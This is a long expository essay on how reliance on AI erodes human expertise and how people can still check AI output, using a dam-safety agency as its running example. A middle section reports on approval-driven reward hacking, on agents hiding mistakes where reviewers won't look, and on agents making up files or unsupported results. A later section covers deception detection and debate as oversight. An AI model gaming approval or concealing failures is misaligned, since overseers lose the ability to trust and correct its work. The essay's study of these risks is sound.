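The organisation with the strong checker made a reasonable choice by its own standards. Over many periods, including those when the checker is down, it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weak checker, and its total costs are lower. It does worse only when the checker is down, missing 41.3 percent of errors compared with 23.0 percent. These averages depend on errors being equally common at all times. If the same change in the work both disables the checker and produces new errors,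 an organisation that planned for equal error rates will have kept too little skill.

A long run of good service also weakens the case for training. Suppose the medium checker is down for the same 20 percent of the time, but in long stretches. For an organisation with no trained skill, the first unit of skill is then worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed, in the model's units of cost. If failures were scattered at random, it would be worth 2.46 whether or not the checker was working. So managers have the least reason to train people just before a long interruption begins, and by the time they have more reason, the first errors have already got through.

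Organisations that bear only part of the harm keep even less skill. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm finds 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent. A dam agency could easily be in this position, because most of the damage from a breach would fall on the town.

The recovery in the last two columns of the table depends on the organisation noticing the failure and starting to retrain at once. If the dam agency used a checker that stopped recognising errors but kept passing reports, nobody would start retraining, and detection would stay low.

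In this model, skill and a checker are substitutes at every level of evidence if the organisation tolerates false alarms on more than 2.28 percent of sound cases. Under a stricter limit they can become complements, meaning that an improvement in one makes the other more valuable. A reviewer who may wrongly flag only 1 percent of sound cases has to be almost certain before objecting. Weak evidence from a single source rarely makes her that certain, so a little more from the checker can make her own evidence useful. In Gan and Gan's example, skill and the checker are complements only where people and checker together find between about 4 and 28 percent of errors. They are never complements if the checker and an untrained person together already find at least half of the errors. An agency with a good checker will normally meet that condition.

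A tool can also complement skill in a way this model leaves out. For example, a program might map water pressure throughout the embankment but leave an engineer to decide what the map means. Improving the map would then help someone who can interpret it more than someone who can't. The agency could check its test results for this effect. If the program raises the squared d' of skilled reviewers more than that of unskilled ones, improving the program may strengthen the case for training.

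### Who gets trained when workers can leave

Gan and Gan's reviewers contribute evidence even while the checker is working. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies the case where people matter only when the machine fails, so a better machine does not by itself make their skill less valuable. The paper distinguishes an AI's capability, or how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, or how often it works. An employer decides how much of the work to pass through a person who is currently worse at it than the AI. Passing work through that person lowers output today but affects how skilled they will be later.

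In Singh and colleagues' model, people lose skill while the AI does the work and gain it by staying involved. They learn fastest from an AI that usually works but sometimes fails, because they need good output to learn from and failures to practise on. At the learning and erosion rates in the paper's figures, a worker whose AI fails 45 percent of the time keeps her skill if she is involved in 57 percent of the work. If the AI fails only 5 percent of the time, she needs to be involved in 92 percent. As the AI becomes more reliable, her skill is needed less often, but she has to be involved in more of the work to keep it.

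If workers cannot leave, their employer trains them only as a fallback for when the AI fails. The employer picks a skill level that would be good enough for that and brings workers up to it. The least skilled therefore get the most involvement, since they also learn the most from each hour and have lower wages. The employer lowers the target if it expects the AI to fail less often in future. Expecting the AI to become more capable does not change the target, because workers take over only when the AI is not working.

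When workers are free to change jobs, training can move from the least skilled workers to the most skilled of those still below the AI. Singh and colleagues assume that market rates and salary bands fix wages, so employers compete by offering work that builds skill. That offer appeals most to people whose skill is already close to the AI's, because in the model wages rise more steeply at higher levels of skill. The employer also loses little output by involving them, since the AI would have done the work only slightly better.

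The reversal depends on several conditions. Workers must care enough about what a job teaches them to choose employers on that basis. Training then rises steadily with skill if the extra revenue a skilled worker brings in when the AI fails covers her higher wage. Singh and colleagues prove the result for the last period of a two-period model, when nobody needs a future fallback, and for workers in a band just below the AI's level. If workers respond only weakly to training, their freedom to leave has the effect economists have traditionally expected, and employers train less than they would if nobody could leave, because a rival may hire the people they have trained. One of two identical firms may even build skill while the other draws on the shared pool of workers.

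Competing employers train workers more when the AI is more capable, because workers have more to learn from it, whereas greater capability made no difference to the single employer. Greater reliability can either increase or reduce training.

The reversal would hurt the dam agency. Its junior engineers are furthest below the AI in skill, so they would get the least hands-on work, even though they must replace the two seniors. But the model also depends on employers being able to see how skilled someone is. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, novices and stronger programmers produced equally accurate code once they had an AI agent. If a rival agency cannot tell a good reviewer from a poor one, it has no reason to pay the good one more, and engineers have less reason to choose a job that would make them good reviewers.

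Some managers know about the problem. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they were already seeing deskilling, and more than 60 percent expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. These answers are impressions and don't measure skill, but they suggest that ignorance is not the only reason employers let skills decline.

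### Fewer beginners

An employer can also save money by hiring fewer beginners. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a model by Ide (2025) in which firms automate entry-level tasks. In that model, novices work alongside experts and learn tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down. Automating the novices' tasks interrupts this learning and can reduce long-run growth.

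Young people may be finding less of this work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The cause is in dispute, and other researchers attribute more of the fall to remote work.

A shortage of beginners now, whatever its cause, would leave fewer people who could become senior in ten or fifteen years. But if remote work is mainly responsible, changing how employers use AI would do little to bring the beginners back. The employment figures also don't show what the young people who are hired learn to do, which matters most for verification. A profession could hire fewer beginners and train them better, or hire as many as before and have them approve AI reports all day, as the dam agency does. A figure that combines many occupations also doesn't show what is happening in one small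 specialty, where losing a few trainees could matter a great deal.

### How a whole profession's knowledge could thin out

The loss of experts described so far happens within each employer. Acemoglu and colleagues consider what happens to the knowledge that everyone in a field shares. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how water erodes an embankment from within, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as what is happening around a particular piezometer.

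An engineer who investigates an odd reading at her dam learns about that dam and adds slightly to what the profession knows, perhaps by publishing the case or telling colleagues. Almost all of her reward comes from understanding her own dam. Her contribution to the profession's knowledge benefits her too little to notice, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

Then an AI starts giving the engineer good advice about her particular cases. She had studied those cases for her own benefit, and now she has less reason to, so she does less. Her study also added to the field's general knowledge as a by-product, and that contribution shrinks too. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so a field that adds less to it will end up with less of it. In the model, knowledge of a particular case has no value without general knowledge. As general knowledge declines, the engineer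 gains less from studying her own cases, and she cuts her effort again.

Acemoglu and colleagues write this process as an equation. With X for the stock of general knowledge this period and X′ for the stock in the next,

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who share what they learn, λ is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods. X is a precision, so a higher X means less uncertainty.

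Whether the decline continues until no knowledge is left depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the return to it falls. Economists measure this by an elasticity, the percentage change in effort for a 1 percent change in the return. The critical value in this model is 4. Suppose the stock of general knowledge is already small and falls to a quarter of its size. The return to effort halves, because it varies with the square root of the stock, and the effort needed to keep the stock from shrinking further falls to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 4, actual effort also falls to a sixteenth, which is one half to the fourth power. If the elasticity is higher, people do less than is needed and the stock shrinks to nothing, while if it is lower, they do more than is needed and the stock recovers.

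If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of general knowledge settles at a single positive level, which is lower when the AI is more accurate. If the elasticity is above 4 and the AI is not too accurate, there are two possible outcomes. A field that starts above a critical level of general knowledge keeps much of it, while one that starts below that level loses it all. A more accurate AI raises the critical level, and beyond a certain accuracy the field loses all its general knowledge regardless of how much it had at the start.

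The same model implies that people are best off with an AI of limited accuracy. Some accuracy improves their decisions, but beyond a point they lose more from the decline in general knowledge than they gain from better advice. By contrast, wider sharing of what people learn always helps, because each person's effort then adds to the knowledge of a larger group.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critical appraisal of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) add that as general knowledge thins, the AI's own recommendations become less reliable, because the AI draws on the same knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that AI systems depend on human knowledge, but their equations fix the AI's accuracy about each case. In their model, the AI's advice is as accurate as ever after a collapse, but it is useless because nobody has the general knowledge to act on it. Kallel and El Louadi's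 own simplified equations also treat the AI's accuracy as given, so their claim that it declines rests on their verbal argument.

The argument is still plausible. If dams begin to fail in a new way and no engineer investigates or writes up the first cases, an AI that learns from engineers' reports will have no record of them to learn from. Kallel and El Louadi also mention an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in which AI models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lost the rarer kinds of data. They offer it only as an analogy, since that loss is a statistical effect unrelated to people's incentives, but rare cases are the ones a dam safety agency most needs to keep.

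### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. They expect it to vary widely. They argue that doctors, lawyers and engineers will not abandon their training just because a machine answers well, since liability, licensing and professional pride sustain their effort. This may be too optimistic about the kind of effort that matters. A licence can oblige an engineer to attend courses and sign reports, but she can do both without working out why the water pressure is rising, which is the work that adds to shared knowledge.

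Measuring the elasticity will be difficult. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting their public contributions, such as documentation and explanations of how they solved a problem. But they define elasticity as the response of effort to the AI's accuracy, while the critical value of 4 is for the response of effort to the return on effort, so researchers could not directly compare an estimate of the first with 4. Kallel and El Louadi also warn that people may adjust more over decades than a study of a few years would show.

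Another objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. They add that AI may help people share more, for example by turning a difficult case into a publishable report. Acemoglu and colleagues consider both possibilities in extensions of their model. If AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though a more accurate AI still reduces it. If AI improves sharing, general knowledge still vanishes as the AI becomes extremely accurate, unless sharing improves quickly enough to outweigh the lost effort.

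The extensions do not fully answer the objection, because they hold the AI's own contribution fixed as its accuracy grows. Kallel and El Louadi let it grow with accuracy, and then the stock can rise. Which version is more realistic probably depends on the field. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to generate genuine knowledge where a machine can check the result, as in formal proofs, and much less where verification is slow or costly. Dam safety is in the second group.

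Kallel and El Louadi also criticise the model for fixing its two categories of knowledge in advance. New technology often creates new skills, and people may become expert at framing problems for an AI and judging its output. This is only partly reassuring for verification, because someone skilled at directing an AI would still need to know how water moves through an embankment to see that the report misinterprets the piezometer data.

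Kallel and El Louadi also note that people feared earlier inventions in much the same way. Plato has Socrates warn that writing will make learners forgetful, and the printing press and the internet raised similar worries, yet knowledge grew. They see this history as a reason to be less confident in any new alarm, but accept that AI may be different because it can replace the reasoning itself, while writing only stored the results.

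Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model consists of identical cohorts, with no overlap between generations and no differences in what people want. She argues that adding overlap and varied preferences would change its conclusions about when knowledge is stable. Both could matter at the dam agency. Its two senior engineers overlap with the juniors and could teach them, and a few people in any field will investigate odd readings out of curiosity even when they aren't rewarded for it. Whether a few such people are enough to preserve expertise would depend on how many there are and whether anyone learns from them.

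The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), which found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on topics that ChatGPT covers well. Programmers may be reasoning as much as before, but in private chats and company documents where researchers cannot see it. Even if public sharing has shrunk, these studies do not show that programmers know less or that AI systems have become worse at programming.

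Acemoglu and colleagues also consider having a regulator add noise to the AI's advice, first suppressing it completely so that people rebuild their knowledge, then allowing it up to the best level of accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically unrealistic, because no company wants to make its product worse and countries that lead in AI have little interest in a cap. They prefer the other recommendation drawn from the model, which is to share human knowledge better. Dam agencies could do this by publishing their investigations of odd readings, including readings that turned out to be harmless, but they would still need engineers to carry out the investigations.

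### When weak approvals become training data

People's loss of skill can more directly harm an AI that learns from them. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model an AI that pools what people know in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. They find that some ways of weighting its training data reliably improve what people learn across a broad range of settings, but only if the AI updates slowly enough. AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data do better, and replacing several of them with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect. That gives a dam agency some reason to prefer a specialised system.

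Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that begins when a developer counts hasty approvals as successes. Developers often judge AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. Reviewers who are tired or have lost their skills object less. Training then rewards whatever wins quick approval, which makes the next version easier to approve without thought and gives its reviewers even less practice at thinking through its work.

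At the dam agency, this could begin with the AI attributing an unusual reading to a faulty piezometer. Reviewers accept the explanation because it is familiar and lets them close the file. The developer trains the next version on the accepted reports, and that version gives this explanation more often and with more confidence.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Here the score is approval, but the developer wanted correct work that somebody had examined carefully. They also raise the worse possibility that an agent could predict what its reviewer was unlikely to inspect and keep its mistakes there. Some agents have already hidden failures from their users, for instance by making up files or presenting unsupported results.

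There is evidence for separate parts of the loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that flattered them. They also cite a study of real conversations with the AI system Claude, in which users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. But no study they cite follows one system through several rounds of training while its reviewers lose skill. A developer could test the idea by training two copies of a system, one on approvals from practised reviewers and the other on those from unpractised reviewers, and comparing their errors on cases with known answers.

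The loop should be weaker where developers have something better than approval to train on. Code can fail a test no matter how persuasive its description is. A strong AI can also sometimes do better than the weak supervisor whose labels it learned from, so poor approvals don't necessarily produce an equally poor system. Dam safety has no comparable quick test, so the reviewers' judgement has more influence on training.

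Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers audit approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing, and watch whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. Either check could reveal the problem before it enters another round of training. Replacing human ratings with another AI's would remove the tired reviewer, but Mitchell and colleagues see that as a further loss of human correction.

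## Sorting questions by how their answers can be checked

The dam agency's staff may be able to check much of the AI's report even if they can't judge it as a whole. A computer can repeat the arithmetic, and a technician can measure some of the water pressures. The agency needs scarce expertise only for the rest, so it should sort the report's questions before deciding whom to ask. It can do this in three steps.

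1. Ask whether someone can state the question so exactly that a program could test any proposed answer. If so, a machine can verify the answer.
2. If not, ask whether anything observable would turn out differently if the answer were wrong. If nothing would, the answer rests on judgement throughout.
3. If something would, ask whether it will happen before a mistake does serious harm, and often enough to tell a sound answer from a lucky one. If so, events will soon test the answer. If not, they will test it too late or only once.

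How a question is sorted depends partly on the decision it informs. The agency can check a forecast of this winter's seepage against the actual seepage if it can wait until spring to decide, but not if it must decide today. Sorting also takes some knowledge of the field. Someone who has never worked with piezometers may treat the AI's explanation of the odd readings as a matter of opinion, without realising that a second instrument could test it.

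### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions to find the answer, 83 and 97, but checking that answer takes one multiplication. For suitably chosen numbers of six hundred digits, no publicly known method lets ordinary computers find the factors in a practical time, yet a computer can multiply the factors in an instant. The checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the answer, or to trust whoever found it.

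Engineering has similar cases. A model of the water pressure inside an embankment may consist of thousands of equations, which take a specialised program to solve. But a much simpler program can put the solution back into the equations and check whether the two sides match.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study how a person with limited time could check an AI's claims in this way. One of their examples is a matrix product, a table of numbers calculated from two other tables. If each table has 100 rows and 100 columns, the standard method of calculating the product takes a million multiplications. Freivalds' check instead multiplies the tables by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes at most 30,000 multiplications. Even if the AI is trying to deceive the checker, a wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so it would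 pass ten independent tests less than once in a thousand attempts.

Checking a claim that something does not exist is often no easier than reaching it in the first place. Multiplying 83 by 97 shows that 8,051 has factors, but if an AI said that some large number had no factor below a million, the obvious way to check would be to repeat the search. Likewise, an engineer can prove that water is getting through an embankment by showing where it comes out, but she can't prove in the same way that there is no path for it anywhere. The conclusion that the reservoir can stay full is largely a claim of this kind.

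Spot checks are also likely to miss a single mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If the schedule violates one of its 200 requirements, checking 20 will reveal the conflict only 10 percent of the time. A reviewer who samples sentences from the dam report would have about the same chance of reaching the one about the piezometer.

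People make mistakes in checking too. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues propose, the reviewer rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. If she wrongly fails 2 percent of the checks that should pass, a true claim has only a 67 percent chance of passing 20 checks. Adding checks makes her less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one.

Even a perfect check may cover less than the agency asked about. For example, the pressures may satisfy every equation even though the equations leave out a layer of sand. Anyone who relies on a machine's check therefore needs to know the dam well enough to see what the check covered.

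### What a Lean proof guarantees

Formal proof is the strictest kind of machine check. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, is a program that checks mathematical arguments. A mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, which makes every definition and step explicit. A small part of the program, called the kernel, then checks that each step follows by fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if one doesn't, regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

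A Lean proof can still contain shortcuts. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof so that the writer can return to it later, and a writer can also add axioms, which are statements that Lean treats as true. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual standard for success, which forbids both "sorry" and extra axioms. A computer can check for either one.

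The computer cannot so easily check that the formal theorem is the one somebody wanted to prove. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that every cross-section of the dam has an adequate safety margin, and an AI writes this as a claim about every cross-section in a certain list. If the list is empty, the claim is true, because the list contains no cross-section with an inadequate margin. Lean will accept the proof, even though it shows nothing about the dam's safety. To notice the problem, someone has to understand the formal statement and know what the engineer meant. This is usually much less work than following the proof, since the statement and its definitions tend to be far shorter.

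Even specialists often get such statements wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a project that translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand. People reviewed the translations, and several AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. Another seven theorems were false as printed because the original papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by 2 October 2026. The audits show that AI can help a checker with this task, but the translation project's members still had to decide which reported mistakes were real.

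A Lean proof also may not match the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the expression x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an AI a wrong proof of this fact, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the AI to put the argument into Lean, it corrected the factorisation and produced a valid proof. The Lean proof established that the theorem was true, even though the written argument was wrong.

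Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between a paper and its Lean proof in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and published a paper with a Lean proof. In one step, the paper claims to control a result using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean version needs five, so it is a weaker claim. In another step, the two use different arguments and reach different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues do not say the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

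Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, provided the formal statement is right, but someone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step. Mathematicians do want to reuse such steps. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) collects lemmas and constructions from OpenAI's later results and leaves their validity for further study. *Unit* (2026) proposes giving each concept and lemma in the text a counterpart in the formal proof so that readers can compare them more easily, one by one, although matching names would not prove that the arguments are the same.

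### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness (OpenAI, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, which an unreleased model had produced after being given roughly 4,000 problems (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Only about 42 percent of the main results in this second release had Lean proofs (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

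OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, correcting proofs and claims and adding missing conditions. The error behind the withdrawals was found only after publication, and accounts differ on who found it. OpenAI says that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, says that experts detected the error.

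Checking the other results without Lean proofs takes specialists a long time. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described its model's attempts at ten research problems and said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thought seven of them notable, and that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among those without Lean proofs.

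Experience with other OpenAI papers fits his expectation. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI referee called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, so the mistakes could have harmed readers who reused the faulty steps but not those who needed only the conclusions.

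By late November, few of the October results had been publicly shown to be wrong. This is only weak evidence that the rest are correct, because a false result can stand for a long time if hardly anyone is able to read the proof. One mathematician said a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Even a Lean proof does not mean that anyone has understood the argument. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which claims that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the day after the release, reported that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently almost none of the released proofs had yet been understood by any human.

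In later cases, OpenAI involved outside specialists sooner. At the end of October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that there is a limit on how quickly any algorithm can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that three researchers are leading the check, two of whom helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, and that OpenAI published the Lean code at their request. OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This kind of review is possible only while physicists are still trained to follow such proofs.

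Lean also can't show whether a result is new, because a valid proof doesn't rule out an earlier solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions that he had missed.

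### When the answer key is wrong

A computer can also check an answer by comparing it with a reference answer or by running tests on it, but the experts who write those answers and tests make mistakes.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can compare with a key. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The automatic grader could not have found errors in the key by itself, because it marks any answer that differs from the key as wrong. Strong AI systems that keep disagreeing with the key can draw attention to a suspect problem. Someone who understands the mathematics then has to work out whether the mistake is in the key, the problem or the AI's answer.

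SWE-bench Verified uses software tests to check solutions to 500 programming problems. It is called "Verified" because human developers screened the problems earlier. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that AI models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors found these flaws by examining the failures. Recognising such a flaw requires someone to see that a rejected program does what the problem asked for.

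OpenAI chose problems that models had difficulty solving, so the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to all 500. This choice would also have hidden most cases of the opposite mistake, where tests accept faulty programs, because those would mostly be among the problems that models appeared to solve. This mistake matters most to someone deciding whether to trust an AI.

Without experts to correct these errors, developers could have concluded that their systems had reached a limit, or trained them to reproduce the wrong answers in the key. The dam agency faces the same risk with the test cases its two senior engineers leave behind. Some of their reference answers will be wrong, and when a reviewer or an AI disagrees with one, someone will need enough skill to re-examine the case.

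### Answers that events will test

The agency can test whether the piezometer is faulty by installing a second instrument nearby. If the new readings also rise, the old instrument is probably working and the AI is probably wrong. A younger engineer could understand that result even if he could not do a stability analysis.

The engineer would need more skill to design the test, which has to give different results depending on whether the instrument is faulty or water is making a path through the dam. The agency learns nothing about the piezometer if the AI correctly predicts that the reservoir will fall in summer. The engineer also has to know where to drill, because careless drilling can damage an embankment. And he has to know the soil, since an instrument in a different layer might give normal readings a few metres from a real leak.

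The agency's own precautions can make a test misleading. If it lowers the reservoir because of the odd readings, the pressure may fall and the leak may stop showing. Staff could then wrongly conclude there was never a problem.

A flood would be the decisive test of the dam as a whole, but it may come too late to help. The uneventful years before it provide little evidence that the dam is sound. If a dam with a hidden leak has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, it has an 82 percent chance of still standing after ten years, so ten years without a failure hardly distinguish it from a sound dam.

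In the meantime the agency has to use indirect evidence, such as the history of similar dams or the AI's record on questions that people could check. The checker needs to know whether those dams resemble this one in the ways that matter. The comparison will mislead her if the other dams had a different kind of foundation and nobody thought to ask.

### Judgement, and why splitting a question does not remove it

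No event would settle some questions, such as how much risk to the town is acceptable in return for a reliable water supply. Someone checking an answer needs to understand the consequences and the people who will bear them, and can be misled by a confident argument or by the agreement of colleagues who share the same assumptions. The agency also needs judgement for questions that events will test too late, because it must act before it knows the result.

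Breaking a difficult question into smaller ones can make it easier to judge. Many proposals for scalable oversight rely on this, including debate, where the judge may need to examine only one disputed point. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that breaking questions down will not be enough for some of the most important ones. The paper is about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. If AI agents take over this research, somebody will have to combine many of their findings into an overall assessment of whether the next system is safe.

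Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, whose results people can verify and experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph even if they can't define what a bus is. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

Suppose a method for detecting deception works on a small AI model that researchers deliberately trained to deceive people. Someone assessing a much more powerful system can check the experiment's code and statistics separately, but she still has to decide how relevant the experiment is to that system. If she gives it too much weight, every safety assessment that relies on it may be wrong. Current oversight methods assume that one person can answer each part of a question clearly and correctly, but even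 experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment is.

The difficulty returns when the parts are combined. Suppose three analyses each conclude that the dam is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in one case out of a thousand. But if the only serious risk is that all three relied on the AI's decision to ignore the piezometer, they will all be wrong in one case out of ten. A reviewer who sees only one analysis cannot tell that the others rely on the same decision. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example of ten research papers that share an unrecognised assumption. Two of the withdrawn mathematics manuscripts failed because of an error in a third.

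Some experimental evidence suggests that splitting a review can cause problems. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting still helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they say nobody yet knows how often this is true in alignment research. Their paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often the method fails. They suggest testing it on questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, and on completed research that the AI has not seen. Dam engineers have one advantage over alignment researchers, which is that they can learn from records of past failures. But a part that an experienced engineer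 can judge easily may be too hard for her successor, so a method that works today could stop working as a profession loses its expertise.

### The dam question in parts

The agency could divide the question of whether the reservoir can stay full as follows.

| Part of the question | How the agency can check it | What the checker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI calculate the safety margins correctly from its inputs? | A machine can verify it by running the calculation again in a separate program | Whether the inputs match the drawings and measurements |
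| Is the piezometer faulty? | Events will soon test it, once a second instrument is in place | Where to put the instrument and what its readings would mean |
| Will the embankment survive an extreme flood with the reservoir full? | Events will test it too late or only once | Which past dams are similar enough to learn from |
| How much weight should the odd readings carry against the reassuring evidence? | It rests on judgement | How embankments fail, and which pieces of evidence share an assumption |
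| Is the remaining risk to the town acceptable? | It rests on judgement | What a breach or a water shortage would do to the people affected |

The younger staff could handle the first two parts with a written procedure and some training. That might be enough to catch the mistake in this year's report, since a second piezometer would probably show the pressure rising. But somebody has to suspect the AI's explanation before the agency will pay for the borehole. Next year's mistake may be one that no written procedure covers, such as a type of failure the report doesn't mention. The senior engineers' experience is most valuable for finding what the report leaves out.

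## Using debate between AIs to help a judge without expertise

The younger engineers at the dam agency may not notice what the AI's report leaves out, but another AI might point it out to them. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know far less than either of them picks the winner. The judge only has to decide which AI is right about a disputed point. How much easier this is than analysing the dam depends on how far the debate narrows the dispute and which skills the judge still has.

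### How a debate works

Suppose one AI defends the conclusion that the reservoir can stay full and another challenges it. One of the defender's reasons is that the piezometer with rising readings is faulty. The challenger picks that reason to dispute, claiming that the readings follow the reservoir's water level, which a faulty instrument's readings would not do. The defender replies that the two just happened to rise during the same wet spring. The challenger then points to a dry October when the agency refilled the reservoir from upstream and the readings rose within a week. A junior engineer can look up the readings for that October, and the challenger wins if it described them correctly.

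In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give a similar example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program and another criticises it. Their dispute narrows until it depends on which version of a software library the company has installed. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. The developer rewards the AI that wins the debate, so each AI has an incentive to expose the other's false claims. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A false conclusion needs a false claim to support it, and an opponent of equal ability should be able to find that claim, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

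An agency could also use debate to help its staff judge a single answer. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question the AI. The dam agency's current arrangement resembles consultancy because one AI writes the report and no other AI argues against it.

### What the theory guarantees

Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited computing power could use debate to settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. These include problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. But the proof assumes that the two debaters have unlimited computing power.

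Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how much of a debate the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. In their method, called cross-examination, the defender writes down every step of a calculation, the challenger points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation has about a million steps, the judge reads 20 binary digits to learn which step the challenger means, then three more for that step's result and its two inputs. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one digit. The judge must still know the rule for the disputed step, and the number of digits doesn't measure how long a person would need to apply it.

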